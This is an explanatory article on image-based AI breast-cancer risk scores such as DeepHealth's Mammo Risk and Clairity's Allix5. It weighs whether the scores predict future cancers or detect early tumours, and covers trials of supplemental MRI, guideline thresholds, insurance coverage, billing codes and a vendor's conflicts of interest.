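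The Emory test is the more convincing one because its participants came from another health system. Its published confidence interval, 0.69 to 0.75, looks narrow for 111 cancers, since a standard approximation gives about 0.67 to 0.77.

These results show no advantage for 3D exams over 2D ones. At Emory, the model for synthetic images scored 0.72 and the 2D model scored 0.74, but they were tested on different groups of women. A synthetic image also lacks most of the depth information in a 3D exam, so a model that analysed the slices might do better.

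WashU says the software, then called Prognosia Breast, uses one exam and the woman's age. The same announcement includes the developers' claim that it is 2.2 times more accurate than questionnaires, but does not specify the measure of accuracy. The 2.2 figure is not the ratio of the AUCs, 0.72 and 0.56. Lunit lists the 2024 study on its website, but the abstract does not name INSIGHT Risk. The version Lunit submitted to the FDA may also differ from the one the researchers tested.

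### What has been published about Mammo Risk

By early December 2026, no accuracy figure for Mammo Risk had turned up in a journal, in reports of its clearance or in news coverage of the Radiological Society of North America's 2026 meeting. The independent study that Yesil mentions could be larger than the New York team's test, but nobody can compare their results without an AUC.

It is also unclear whether Mammo Risk uses earlier mammograms. The product announcement in Imaging Technology News refers only to analysing "a 3D mammogram", which suggests a single exam. DeepHealth's detection software, Mammo Dx, now takes a woman's previous exams into account, according to AuntMinnie's *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for two mammography AI tools*.

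## Whether the software predicts future cancers or notices early ones

An image-based model can give a woman a high score because cancer often develops in breast tissue like hers, or because she already has a small tumour that the radiologist did not see. A woman with a hidden tumour needs a further test, such as an MRI, as soon as possible, whereas one with high-risk tissue and no tumour has time to consider a preventive drug and plan closer screening over many years.

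The percentage alone doesn't show which woman is which. Suppose 1,000 women each have a five-year risk of 6%, so that about 60 of them will get a diagnosis. If 40 of the 60 already have a tumour and an MRI finds every one, the remaining 960 women have a risk of about 2%. If only 10 already have a tumour, the remaining 990 have a risk of about 5%, and a clear MRI should reassure them much less. (These numbers are invented.)

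The line between predicting a future cancer and noticing an early one is blurry, because breast tissue can pass through abnormal stages before an invasive cancer forms, and most studies count one of those stages, ductal carcinoma in situ, as cancer.

### Allix5 with and without current cancers

Allix5's published results give a rough idea of how much visible tumours contribute to a risk model's success. The tenth of exams with the highest scores accounted for about 29% of the cancers found within five years. Excluding cancers that doctors found by following up the same mammogram lowered that share to about 22%. Scores unrelated to cancer would give 10%, so Allix5 also predicted cancers that nobody had yet found, though less well.

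The same figures imply that roughly 60% of the current cancers were in the top tenth. Allix5 therefore responds strongly to tumours that radiologists can see, although Clairity does not sell it for detection. It probably also responds to some that they miss.

This may also explain why Allix5 overestimated risk in the top tenth once Clairity excluded current cancers. Its percentages fit a population that includes women with visible tumours. When a radiologist finds nothing suspicious, a woman's risk falls, but her score stays the same because Allix5 uses only the images.

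Excluding current cancers still leaves in the results those that radiologists missed. If the radiologist overlooked a tumour, nobody followed up the mammogram, so the cancer did not count as current. A doctor might then diagnose it a year later, and it would count as a correct prediction by Allix5.

Some tumours that radiologists did notice could also remain. According to the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces, the readings that Clairity treated as positive included "probably benign" findings. Doctors commonly recheck these after about six months, well past the 90-day limit for a confirming biopsy.

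*Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews in which 20% to 30% of cancers had left visible signs on an earlier mammogram. Radiologists find such signs more easily when they know that cancer followed, so this does not mean they should have caught them all at the time.

### Detection software also predicts later cancers

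If much of a risk model's success comes from noticing early tumours, software built to find tumours should also predict later diagnoses. The 2023 study *Comparison of Mammography AI Algorithms with a Clinical Risk Model* showed that it does. Vignesh Arasu of Kaiser Permanente Northern California and colleagues started with 324,009 women with clear mammograms. They analysed a random sample of 13,628 and all 4,584 who developed cancer within five years.

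RSNA's *AI Outperformed Standard Risk Model for Predicting Breast Cancer* (2023) reports that the top tenth of scores from each of the five algorithms contained 24% to 28% of the cancers, compared with 21% for the clinical model. Even algorithms trained for periods as short as three months could predict cancers up to five years ahead.

Arasu concluded that the algorithms were identifying both missed cancers and features of the tissue. That is plausible, but the study could not measure how much each contributed. It relied on radiologists and follow-up tests to establish that a woman had no visible cancer in 2016, so it could not identify the tumours they had missed.

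Lauritzen, von Euler-Chelpin and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Breast Cancer Risk by Combining AI for Lesion Detection*, combined the score from ScreenPoint's detection software, Transpara, with a score for breast texture. They expected the detection score to be better at predicting short-term risk and the texture score to be better at predicting long-term risk. A small neural network merged the two scores with each woman's age and breast density.

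The researchers tested the combined detection and texture model on more than 119,000 Danish women. According to RSNA's *Combining AI Models Improves Breast Cancer Risk Assessment* (2023), it did better overall than either model alone. The women with the highest 10% of its scores accounted for 44% of interval cancers, which appear between routine screenings, and 34% of long-term cancers.

This suggests that tumour-like spots and general texture carry partly different information. It is not proof, because averaging two imperfect measures of the same thing can also improve a prediction.

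A Norwegian study, *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection*, found that a detection algorithm could estimate the risk of cancer from mammograms taken four to six years before diagnosis, at least as well as established questionnaire-based models. The difference between the scores of a woman's two breasts predicted cancer as well as the score for the whole exam. Inherited risk and hormones affect both breasts, so a difference between them suggests something local, such as a very early tumour or a patch of changing tissue.

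Risk models also tend to do better on cancers that appear soon. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, a 2026 study, tested Mirai and algorithms from iCAD, ScreenPoint and Google on 112,621 UK mammograms that radiologists had read as negative. The AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.72 for all later cancers and from 0.67 to 0.77 for interval cancers. Detecting early tumours would produce this difference, though the lower range for all cancers also shows that the models were not merely finding cancers about to appear.

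### How scores change before a diagnosis

Constance Lehman and colleagues tracked women's risk scores over time in a 2026 *Radiology* study of 158,807 mammograms from 54,014 women at six imaging sites. Of these women, 817 had cancer. Lehman runs Clairity, but the study used Mirai, as Hall (2026) notes in *Mammography Study Shows Dynamic Changes of AI Risk Scores*.

The researchers traced risk scores back from each woman's last screening mammogram in the study. For women with cancer, this was the last one in the year before diagnosis. Their median five-year risk score was 2.1 five to six years before that mammogram and had reached 6.6 by the time it was taken, according to RSNA. The score rose gradually at first and much faster in the final two years. Among women without cancer, the median stayed between 1.8 and 2.2.

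Five to six years before the last mammogram, the women who would develop cancer had a median score within the range of the healthy women's scores. If Mirai mainly measured a lasting predisposition, their scores should have been higher even then. The pattern fits better with a change in the breast, which could be a growing tumour or tissue becoming abnormal before a tumour forms.

This is not conclusive. A median doesn't show whether a minority of women had high scores all along. Half of the women had three mammograms or fewer, so the earliest scores come from a small part of the group.

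The final score of 6.6 is little evidence that the software predicts future cancers. Screening found 83% of the cancers, so in most cases that score came from the mammogram that led to the diagnosis. One 75-year-old woman's score rose from 2.0 in 2015 to 3.6 in 2021, then jumped to 15.3 in 2022, when a new mass was visible in her left breast.

Lehman argues that doctors could use changes in scores to guide prevention, much as they monitor and treat high cholesterol. That may be right for the slow rise in the earlier years, but a sudden jump is a better reason to look for a tumour than to start a preventive drug.

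### Three detection products tested on Swedish mammograms

In June 2026 several news outlets reported that AI could flag breast cancer six or ten years before diagnosis. The reports were based on *Artificial Intelligence Detection Scores in Screening Mammography for Early Breast Cancer Alerts*, a paper in *Radiology* by Sarah Hickman of Barts Health NHS Trust in London, Fredrik Strand of Karolinska University Hospital and colleagues. The researchers applied three commercial detection products, including ones from Vara and Lunit, to 88,963 mammograms from 31,394 Swedish women.

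The researchers set the threshold for a high score at 90% specificity, so each product flagged 10% of the women who stayed free of cancer. The table gives the share of future cancers that each product flagged at that threshold. The ten-year figures come from Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study*, and the others from RSNA's *AI Could Provide ‘Early Alert’ for Breast Cancer 6 Years in Advance*.

| Time before diagnosis | Share of future cancers flagged |
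|---|---|
| 10 years | 12.7% to 17%, depending on the product |
| 6 years | up to 19.7% |
| 4 years | up to 25.2% |
| 2 years | up to 39.3% |

Strand said that about 20% of breast cancers show signs that AI can detect around six years before diagnosis. The true figure is probably lower, because the software would have flagged about 10% of these women even if their mammograms had looked like everyone else's. If 11% of the future cancers had shown a real sign and the software had flagged 10% of the rest by chance, it would have flagged about 20% in total. By the same reasoning, the ten-year result is only slightly better than chance.

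The women in the study were also unusual, since 38.5% of them developed cancer. In an ordinary group of 10,000 women, perhaps 60 would get a diagnosis at a screening six years later. The best product would flag about 12 of the 60, along with about 990 of the others, so a high score that far ahead is a weak reason to test a woman immediately.

The study could not show whether the products had detected tumours or risky tissue, because the researchers did not check whether a high score came from the place where the tumour later appeared. Hall lists this as a limitation.

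### Whether the marks match the later tumour

Martiniussen and colleagues did make that check, in a smaller group. From 281 women in the Norwegian screening programme whose cancers were found at screening, they picked the 61 whom at least one of two detection programs had scored in the top tenth both four years and two years before diagnosis. The programs were Lunit's INSIGHT MMG and one from a Norwegian research centre.

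| | Lunit's program | Norwegian program |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a high score at both earlier screenings | 43 | 47 |
| Mark on the site of the later tumour, four years before | 61% | 57% |
| Same, two years before | 81% | 75% |
| Same, at diagnosis | 98% | 94% |

In more than half of these women, the software had marked the right spot four years early. Two radiologists reviewed the old mammograms, knowing where each tumour would appear. Among the exams the software had marked correctly four years early, they still judged 89% to show nothing or only a vague sign that would probably not have justified calling the woman back.

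This is the most direct evidence that a high score can reflect something radiologists cannot recognise at the site of a future tumour. It doesn't prove that a tumour was already there, because the software could have responded to abnormal tissue from which one later grew.

The result also applies to a minority of cancers. In 26 of the 281 women (9%), Lunit's program gave a high score at both earlier screenings and marked the right place at four years. High scores with a mark in the wrong place may have come from generally risky tissue, a harmless feature or chance. The study covered one hospital and left out interval cancers, which may look different in their early stages.

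Together, the studies suggest that early tumours explain much of what the software detects in the two years before diagnosis. For mammograms taken earlier than that, its predictions are weaker and their cause is harder to determine.

### Does the cause matter if the woman is helped either way?

The cause of a high score arguably makes no practical difference if every woman with a high score has an MRI. The scan may find a tumour that is already present, and women whose scans find nothing can continue with closer screening. Some support for this argument comes from a simulation by Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute and colleagues, who estimated that offering MRI to women with the highest AI scores could find up to 27% of later interval cancers and up to 35% of the cancers from the next screening round, according to AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*.

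The reply works for the decision to offer one prompt MRI. It works less well for the decisions around it.

According to epocrates, Hickman and colleagues suggest that doctors could limit false alarms by waiting for a sustained change in the score over two screenings before acting. This is sensible if the score reflects slowly changing tissue, but if it reflects a tumour, waiting gives the tumour another one or two years to grow.

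A clear MRI makes it much less likely that a woman has a tumour, but it leaves the risk from her breast tissue largely unchanged. A doctor who doesn't know which of the two raised her score cannot say whether she needs one extra scan or a scan every year.

Women who take a preventive drug accept years of side effects to reduce a lasting risk of breast cancer. A woman's five-year percentage may overstate that risk if much of that figure reflects the chance that she already has a tumour.

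Martiniussen and colleagues note that about 93% of the exams in the top tenth of detection scores do not represent cancer. They warn that extra imaging based on a high score alone would greatly increase the number of women called back and strain screening services.

Some hospitals may use a risk model to find tumours. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes a project that ran Mirai immediately after the mammogram and used its one-year risk to select women for a faster process. The researchers estimated from the hospital's earlier mammograms that about 60 in 1,000 women in the top tenth for risk would have cancer. A prompt response makes sense here because the researchers chose a short time span and planned the follow-up around it.

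### What this means for Mammo Risk

Mammo Risk reports the risk of breast cancer within three, four and five years. If these figures are cumulative, as such figures normally are, the three-year risk includes a cancer that a doctor finds two months after the mammogram. Without one- and two-year figures, it is harder to see how much early tumours contribute to the estimate, and the software may seem to predict only distant cancers.

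The three figures could still hint at whether a woman already has a tumour. Ruth's invented risks of 1.4%, 2.0% and 2.6% rise steadily. A woman with 4.0%, 4.3% and 4.6% would have most of her risk in the first three years, a reason to look for a tumour soon. The comparison is useful only if the software estimates the time spans separately for each woman, which Mirai failed to do in Krasnova and colleagues' test. Nobody outside DeepHealth can yet say whether Mammo Risk does so.

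The FDA's rules are also somewhat ambiguous. They define this type of device as one that predicts "future (incident)" breast cancer, but the FDA let Clairity include current cancers in the main test of Allix5. The special controls do not specifically require companies to report results that exclude current cancers. If DeepHealth publishes a single AUC for Mammo Risk, readers will need to check which cancers it covers.

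The warning against using the score to interpret the mammogram can be difficult to follow in practice. Suppose Ruth's radiologist reads her mammogram as normal, and her score then comes back at 12%. Her doctor can consider the score when deciding whether to offer an MRI. But the radiologist would go against the warning by reopening the mammogram and changing the reading because of the score.

The Norwegian results suggest that this restriction would rarely cause a radiologist to miss something visible. Even in exams from two years before diagnosis, the radiologists, who knew where to look, saw a significant or obvious sign in only 11% to 17% of those the software had marked correctly. An MRI would probably be more useful than a second look at the same images.

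DeepHealth could clarify much of this by reporting Mammo Risk's accuracy in women with normal-looking mammograms separately for cancers diagnosed in the first year, the second year, and years three to five. Good results in the later years would be stronger evidence for using the score to plan prevention. If the score were accurate mainly for cancers diagnosed in the first year, clinics would have more reason to follow a high score with immediate imaging.

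## What happens after a high score, and who pays

A risk score changes a woman's care only if it crosses a threshold that her doctor or insurer uses. US organisations have adopted three main thresholds for different purposes.

### Where the thresholds came from

| Threshold | Origin | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 20% over a lifetime | American Cancer Society, 2007 | A recommendation to have MRI as well as mammograms |
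| 1.7% in five years | Eligibility for the preventive drug tamoxifen | A discussion of preventive drugs and, since 2026, of MRI |
| 3% in five years | US Preventive Services Task Force and American Society of Clinical Oncology | Referral to a specialist for advice on prevention and extra screening |

The American Cancer Society recommended the threshold of 20% lifetime risk in 2007 to guide decisions about MRI, according to DenseBreast-info. The average woman's lifetime risk is about 12.5%. Doctors estimate lifetime risk with models that rely heavily on family history, such as Tyrer-Cuzick, not with the Gail model. A woman's estimate falls as she ages because she has fewer years left in which to develop cancer. About 20% of women in their forties are above the threshold, compared with only about 5% of women in their sixties.

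The 1.7% threshold comes from a US trial of tamoxifen in the 1990s and wasn't chosen with MRI in mind. The trial admitted women aged 60 or over, and younger women only if the Gail model put their risk at 1.66% or more, the risk of a typical 60-year-old.

The Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel whose advice affects what US insurers must cover, treats a five-year risk of 3% or more as elevated. The American Society of Clinical Oncology does too, according to Oncology Practice Management's *AI-Based Breast Cancer Risk Technology Fetches FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2025). A higher threshold makes sense for drugs, because the side effects are similar for every woman while the benefit grows with her risk. If tamoxifen halves the risk, 1,000 women at 1.7% would have eight or nine fewer cancers in five years, and 1,000 women at 3% would have 15 fewer.

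### What the guidelines recommend for image-based scores

In spring 2026 the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) added image-based scores to its screening guidelines. RSNA reports that, under the guidelines, women aged 35 and older with a five-year score above 1.7% should consider MRI in addition to a yearly mammogram. Targeted Oncology's *NCCN Updates Breast Cancer Guidelines to Include AI-Based Risk Assessment* (2026) adds that such a score should also lead to a conversation about preventive drugs and lifestyle.

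"Consider" is weaker than "recommend", and NCCN uses "recommend" for women above the lifetime threshold. CURE (2026), a magazine for cancer patients, describes the 1.7% threshold as a prompt for a woman and her doctor to decide together.

NCCN accepts either a Gail estimate or an image-based score. Because the Gail model leaves out noninvasive cancer and some image-based models include it, a woman could score above 1.7% on one and below it on the other even if both were accurate.

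The American Cancer Society and the Task Force set their thresholds years before the FDA authorised the first image-based product. Searches up to early December 2026 found no recommendation from either body on image-based scores. In 2024 the Task Force found too little evidence to recommend for or against extra MRI or ultrasound even for women with dense breasts, a group researchers have studied for much longer than women with high image-based scores.

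### The objection to 1.7%

DenseBreast-info's *New NCCN Guidelines Add 5-Year Risk to Breast Screening* objects that most women over about 58 have a Gail risk above 1.7% simply because of their age. This group includes women with fatty breasts, whose tissue hides little on a mammogram. If everyone in the group sought an MRI, they would compete for appointments with women who have a much higher risk or whose dense tissue could hide a tumour.

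The organisation prefers thresholds that rise with age. It cites work by Graham Colditz and colleagues, who used US cancer statistics to calculate which five-year risk corresponds to a lifetime risk of 20%. The average was 3.16%, but it varied greatly with age. (Colditz also worked on the Washington University model for 3D mammograms.)

| Age | Five-year risk equivalent to the lifetime threshold | Multiple of NCCN's 1.7% |
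|---|---|---|
| 40–44 | 1.34% | 0.8 |
| 45–49 | 2.05% | 1.2 |
| 50–54 | 2.64% | 1.6 |
| 55–59 | 3.3% | 1.9 |
| 60–64 | 4.65% | 2.7 |
| 65–69 | 6.93% | 4.1 |
| 70–74 | 10.85% | 6.4 |

Ruth is 54, and her hypothetical five-year risk is 2.6%. That is above the NCCN threshold of 1.7%, below the Task Force's threshold of 3%, and almost exactly at the level for her age. The same score would be well above the level for a 42-year-old and far below the level for a 67-year-old. A fixed 3% threshold would therefore miss some younger women whom the lifetime rule covers, while a fixed 1.7% threshold would include many older women whom it doesn't cover.

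No direct reply from NCCN had turned up by early December 2026. Supporters of the change argue that traditional methods fail to identify most women who develop breast cancer (e.g. Zapp, 2026, *A Revolution in Breast Cancer Prevention Is Underway*). That is a good argument for using image-based scores, but it does not justify a cut-off of 1.7%, since a higher cut-off could also identify women with no family history.

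A better defence is that an image-based score doesn't have to rise with age as steadily as a Gail estimate does. A 65-year-old with fatty, even-textured breasts might score below 1.7%. The model tested in British Columbia put fewer than a quarter of women above that level, but in Clairity's test of Allix5, well over half of the exams scored above it.

### How many women each threshold would flag

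If 10,000 women got a score and developed cancer at the rates observed in Clairity's ten risk groups, about 258 would be diagnosed within five years. This rough estimate is based on Allix5's published results with current cancers excluded.

| | Cut-off near 3% | Cut-off near 1.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Women flagged | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Flagged women who develop cancer | 137 | 212 |
| Flagged women who do not | 2,863 | 5,788 |
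| Cancers among women not flagged | 121 | 46 |

These figures are approximations for another company's product. The cut-offs fall within risk groups rather than at their boundaries, and the number above 1.7% is probably closer to 6,500. Mammo Risk could flag a very different share of women.

Lowering the threshold from 3% to 1.7% would include 3,000 more women, about 75 of whom develop cancer. That rate, 2.5%, is slightly below the 2.6% average for all 10,000 women. The lower threshold would therefore mean offering extra scans to women whose risk, as a group, is about average. Some of them would benefit, as would some women in any group of that size.

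The higher cut-off has the opposite weakness. Almost half of the cancers (47%) occur among the 7,000 women it doesn't flag.

### A Swedish trial of MRI after a high AI score

The best evidence that acting on an AI score can help women comes from ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial in Stockholm. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes its design and early results. The researchers ran their own software, AISmartDensity, on the mammograms of 59,354 women and selected those with a normal reading and a score in the top 6.9%. They invited 3,821 women, and 1,315 agreed to take part. They randomly assigned 663 to an extra MRI and 652 to no MRI.

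Of the 663 women, 559 had the scan, and it led to a cancer diagnosis in 36 of them. That is 64 cancers per 1,000 scans in women whose mammograms radiologists had just read as normal. Most of the tumours were invasive, with a median size of 13 millimetres.

These early results showed that MRI found more cancers, but not that finding them made a difference. The main results, presented at the RSNA meeting and published in *The Lancet* on 30 November 2026, address that question more directly. The researchers followed the women for 27 months and counted "early detection failures": cancers that appeared between screenings, invasive tumours larger than 15 millimetres, and cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports a rate of 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 without it.

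The difference of about 21 per 1,000 means that roughly 47 women would need an MRI to keep one cancer from being found late, which is impressive for a screening test. But the rates correspond to only about 17 women with late-found cancers in the group without MRI and three in the group with it. A rough calculation suggests that numbers this small are consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from 40% to 95%.

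The trial also appears not to have counted the cancers that the extra MRI found. About a quarter of those 36 cancers had a largest lesion of at least 17 millimetres, and three had reached the lymph nodes. Counting them by the same criteria would have given the MRI group far more than three failures. Leaving them out is defensible, because mammography might have found the same tumours later, when they were larger. But it means that the fivefold difference in failures is not a fivefold difference in the number of large tumours.

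Only 34% of the invited women agreed to take part, and they may differ from those who declined. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which would require many more women and much longer follow-up.

### What the Swedish result means for a five-year score

The Swedish team designed AISmartDensity to choose women for MRI, which is a different job from Mammo Risk's. It combines three models: one for underlying risk, one for the chance that dense tissue is hiding a tumour, and one for suspicious signs on the image. A woman can therefore score highly because she probably already has cancer. MRI might find fewer tumours in a group selected by a five-year risk score.

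The trial offered MRI to women with scores in the top 6.9%, while a risk threshold of 1.7% could include more than half of all women screened. The trial's results support scanning a small group with very high scores, but they don't show that MRI helps women whose risk is close to average.

A clinic using Mammo Risk could follow the Swedish approach by offering MRI to a similarly small share of women. But it would be relying on the untested assumption that the two products select women who benefit equally from MRI.

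### Trials that selected women by breast density or age

Researchers have tested extra scans on women selected in other ways. The Dutch DENSE trial invited some women aged 50 to 75 with extremely dense breasts to have an MRI after a normal mammogram. According to *The paradox of MRI for breast cancer screening*, cancers appeared between screenings in 2.5 per 1,000 of the women invited and 5.0 per 1,000 of those not invited.

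Hall reports that MRI lowered the rate of such cancers by 19.4 per 1,000 in ScreenTrustMRI and by 4.1 per 1,000 in DENSE. The Swedish researchers argue that this favours using AI rather than breast density to choose women for MRI. They are probably right, although the comparison is between two trials in different countries rather than two groups in one trial.

In DENSE, the first round of MRI found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans and the second found 5.8, presumably because the first had already picked up tumours that had built up unseen. The 64 per 1,000 in Stockholm came from a single round, so a programme of repeated scans would probably find fewer cancers each time, and each would cost more to find. Salim and colleagues estimate that finding each cancer with their method costs about the same as with ordinary mammography, but they based the estimate on the first scan.

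Ultrasound is easier to arrange than MRI. In the Japanese J-START trial, women in their forties had either a mammogram alone or a mammogram with ultrasound. According to *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*, adding ultrasound raised the share of cancers found from 77% to 91% and about halved the number that appeared between screenings.

Finding more early cancers does not always reduce the number of advanced ones. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) describes a *JAMA Network Open* study of high-risk women in which MRI found more early-stage cancers than mammography but did not lower the rate of advanced cancer. The extra cancers may have been slow-growing, or the study may have had too few advanced cancers to show a benefit.

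### WISDOM, the US trial of risk-based screening

A risk score can also be used to give some women less screening. WISDOM, a US trial, compared a complete schedule based on each woman's risk with yearly mammograms. *Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening* (Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues, December 2025) reported results for 28,372 women aged 40 to 74. The researchers assigned half to each schedule, and median follow-up was 5.1 years.

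The researchers estimated risk from the sequencing of nine genes, a score that combines many small genetic differences, and a questionnaire-based model that includes breast density. They did not use an image-based AI score. The table shows what they advised for the women in the risk-based half.

| Risk group | Advice | Share of women | Biopsies per 1,000 women per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest: five-year risk of 6% or more, or a high-risk gene variant | Mammogram and MRI in turn, every six months | 2% | 66 |
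| Elevated: top 2.5% for their age | Mammogram every year, advice on prevention | 8% | 32 |
| Average | Mammogram every two years | 63% | 12 |
| Lowest: in their forties, with a five-year risk under 1.3% | No screening until 50 or until risk rises | 27% | 10 |

Screening most women less often did not lead to more cancers at stage IIB or beyond, which was the main question. At that point a tumour is large or has usually spread to lymph nodes. The risk-based half had 21 such cancers and the annual half had 31.

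The researchers had decided in advance to accept the risk-based schedule if it led to fewer than 50 extra advanced cancers per 100,000 women per year. This margin was generous because the rate in the group screened annually was only 48, so the schedule could have been accepted without ruling out a doubling. The actual result was much more reassuring, with a confidence interval from 40 fewer advanced cancers to 4 more.

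*UCSF Study Finds a Better Way to Screen for Breast Cancer* (Fernandez, 2025), published by the university that coordinated the trial, states that the approach can lower the chance of more advanced cancers. The trial did not establish this, because the confidence interval is compatible with no difference.

WISDOM missed its other main goal of reducing biopsies. The biopsy rate was slightly higher in the risk-based half, though the difference could be due to chance. Women in that half had only about 38 fewer mammograms per 1,000 women per year, even though the researchers had advised 90% of them to have a mammogram every two years or none for the time being. Many women probably kept having mammograms more often than advised.

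None of the women in the highest-risk group had an advanced cancer. That is encouraging but weak evidence for six-monthly screening, because the group included only about 280 women. At the average rate for the half screened annually, they would have had about one such cancer in five years.

WISDOM shows that doctors can safely use a risk estimate to set a screening schedule, at least over five years and in a group of volunteers who were mostly White. An image-based score might work too, but it needs its own test. WISDOM also recommended MRI only for women with a five-year risk of at least 6% or a high-risk gene variant. NCCN's risk threshold is much lower, at 1.7%.

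### False alarms, overdiagnosis and false reassurance

The most common harm of extra screening is a false alarm. In ScreenTrustMRI, radiologists asked for more tests after 95 of the 559 scans. Of those 95 women, 36 had cancer, 35 had a biopsy that found none, and 24 had no biopsy and were due for further scans. About one benign biopsy for each cancer is a good ratio for breast screening. In WISDOM, there were almost four biopsies for every cancer.

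The ratio would be worse in women at lower risk, who would have a similar number of false alarms but fewer cancers. If 59 in every 559 scans led to tests that found no cancer, scanning the 3,000 women above the 3% cut-off in the earlier example would produce about 320 false alarms, and scanning the 6,000 women above the lower cut-off would produce about 630. The lower cut-off would add more than 300 false alarms to reach 75 more women who develop cancer within five years, many of whom would not yet have a tumour that an MRI could show.

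Overdiagnosis means finding a real cancer that would never have harmed the woman. It is harder to recognise than a false alarm, because the biopsy is positive and the woman has treatment that appears to have worked. No test can identify which women were overdiagnosed. Researchers estimate how often it occurs by following screened and unscreened groups for many years. If screening only brings diagnoses forward, the unscreened group eventually has as many as the screened group. A lasting excess of diagnoses in the screened group suggests overdiagnosis.

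ScreenTrustMRI has not run long enough for that comparison. Of the 35 tumours with surgical results, only five were high-grade, the kind that tends to grow fastest, and another five were entirely noninvasive. Some of these cancers might never have caused symptoms. But the drop in late-found cancers suggests that MRI also caught clinically important tumours.

The choice of risk model could affect the amount of overdiagnosis. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that Mirai is particularly good at predicting low- and intermediate-grade cancers. If other image-based models are too, extra scans would go to women whose cancers are less likely to be dangerous. Developers could reduce this problem by training models to predict only advanced or fast-growing cancers, though there are fewer of these cancers to learn from.

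A low score can falsely reassure a woman. DenseBreast-info estimates that risk models and AI software identify at best about 70% of the women who will develop breast cancer within five years. It also warns that offering MRI only to women with high AI scores would exclude some women whose dense tissue is hiding a cancer. A score below the threshold is therefore a poor reason to cancel a scan that a woman qualifies for on other grounds.

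For a woman with a very high score and a normal mammogram, the benefit of one MRI probably outweighs these harms. The case is much weaker at a score of 1.7%, where the harms are better documented than the benefits. A search up to early December 2026 found no trial of using an image-based score to decide who is offered preventive drugs.

### Getting the follow-up scan

Wendie Berg, the chief scientific officer of DenseBreast-info, estimates that fewer than a tenth of women who already qualify for MRI have one, according to the North Carolina Medical Society's *Diagnosed With ‘Dense Breasts’?*. The barriers include cost, complexity and lack of awareness, and doctors often have no time to work through a risk assessment with each patient. Software that calculates the risk automatically would save time, but it would not create more MRI appointments, which are especially scarce in rural areas.

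For a woman who cannot have an MRI, DenseBreast-info's *High Increased Risk Dense Breast Screening Guidelines* suggests contrast-enhanced mammography, in which an injected dye highlights tumours, or molecular breast imaging, which uses a small amount of a radioactive tracer. It suggests ultrasound if neither is available. The FDA has not yet approved contrast-enhanced mammography for screening.

Since January 2026, health plans regulated under the Affordable Care Act have had to cover recommended follow-up breast imaging at no cost to the patient, according to AJMC's *AI in Breast Cancer Care Outpaces Coverage and Guidelines* (2026). For a woman whose only qualification is a score above 1.7%, coverage may depend on how the radiologist's report is worded. DenseBreast-info notes that insurers typically pay for an MRI when the report recommends it, but may refuse when the report only advises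 the woman to consider it. Medicare and the health programmes for veterans and military families do not have to cover the MRI in either case.

Ruth's score of 2.6% could therefore lead to an MRI that she has to pay for herself. She would be wise to ask her insurer about coverage before booking it, and to ask her doctor whether anything else in her history supports a firm recommendation for the scan.

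### The billing code that starts in 2027

Payment for the score is separate from payment for the scan. From 1 January 2027, clinics will have a billing code for image-based breast cancer risk assessment. According to DeepHealth's announcement, published by Imaging Technology News, the code is meant to help track use of the technology and collect evidence for later payment decisions.

The US billing code for Mammo Risk does not guarantee payment. The American Medical Association, which maintains the codes, has put this one in Category III, a temporary set for new services. The association's *CPT® Category III Codes* (2026) explains that listing a service there is not a judgement on whether it works or whether insurers should cover it. The association also assigns these services no standard value, so each insurer decides whether to pay and how much.

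To get a permanent Category I code, a service must be widely used, fit current medical practice and have published research showing that it works. When clinics report the temporary code, their billing records will help show how widely they use the software. Those records alone won't show whether the predictions were right, but researchers could link them to later scans and diagnoses.

The association generally archives a Category III code after five years unless it extends the code or makes it permanent. If a woman gets a score in January 2027, her five-year prediction can't be fully checked until January 2032, about when the code is due to expire. Other evidence, such as how many women have an MRI and what the scans show, will be available sooner.

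### What women pay for the score

Women can have their mammograms sent to Clairity and receive a five-year risk estimate for a fee, according to DenseBreast-info, but no public price had been found by early December 2026. At Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, a woman can ask for the assessment at her mammogram appointment or through her own doctor. A doctor then reviews the result, and the woman can choose to see a breast specialist, according to AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC*.

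DenseBreast-info warns that some clinics have no consistent policy on which scores should lead to an MRI, so a woman could pay for a score that her clinic does not know how to use.

No price for Mammo Risk was found. RadNet has previously charged women about $40 for an optional AI reading of their mammograms, which looks for existing cancer and does not predict risk. Insurers do not pay separately for such readings. Some US clinics charge patients for the software, while others include it in the ordinary price of a mammogram.

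A fee limits who benefits from Mammo Risk. Women who can afford the score are also more likely to be able to afford an MRI that their insurer won't cover. If RadNet included the score in every mammogram at no extra charge, the fee would no longer be a barrier, but many more women could learn that they are at high risk and be unable to afford the MRI.

### When one company sells the score and the scan

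RadNet, which owns DeepHealth, also performs MRI and ultrasound at its centres, so a score of 1.8% rather than 1.6% could bring it payment for another scan as well as for the software. A company that sells only software earns the same from either score.

DeepHealth is adding products for other stages of breast care. *DeepHealth Expands Breast Suite with New FDA-Cleared AI Capabilities* (Axente, 2026) promotes the company's breast products as an "end-to-end suite". DeepHealth also has FDA clearance for software that reads breast ultrasound scans and expected to introduce it across RadNet's centres by the end of the year, according to AuntMinnie's *DeepHealth lands FDA nod for breast ultrasound AI software*.

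This interest could do the most harm through the choice of threshold. In the Allix5 example, a cut-off near 1.7% makes twice as many women candidates for an extra scan as a cut-off near 3%. RadNet could benefit just by following the NCCN guideline, which an independent body wrote, without altering the software or exaggerating anyone's risk. If the software slightly overestimated risk, the effect would be similar, and RadNet would have less financial reason to look for that error than for an underestimate.

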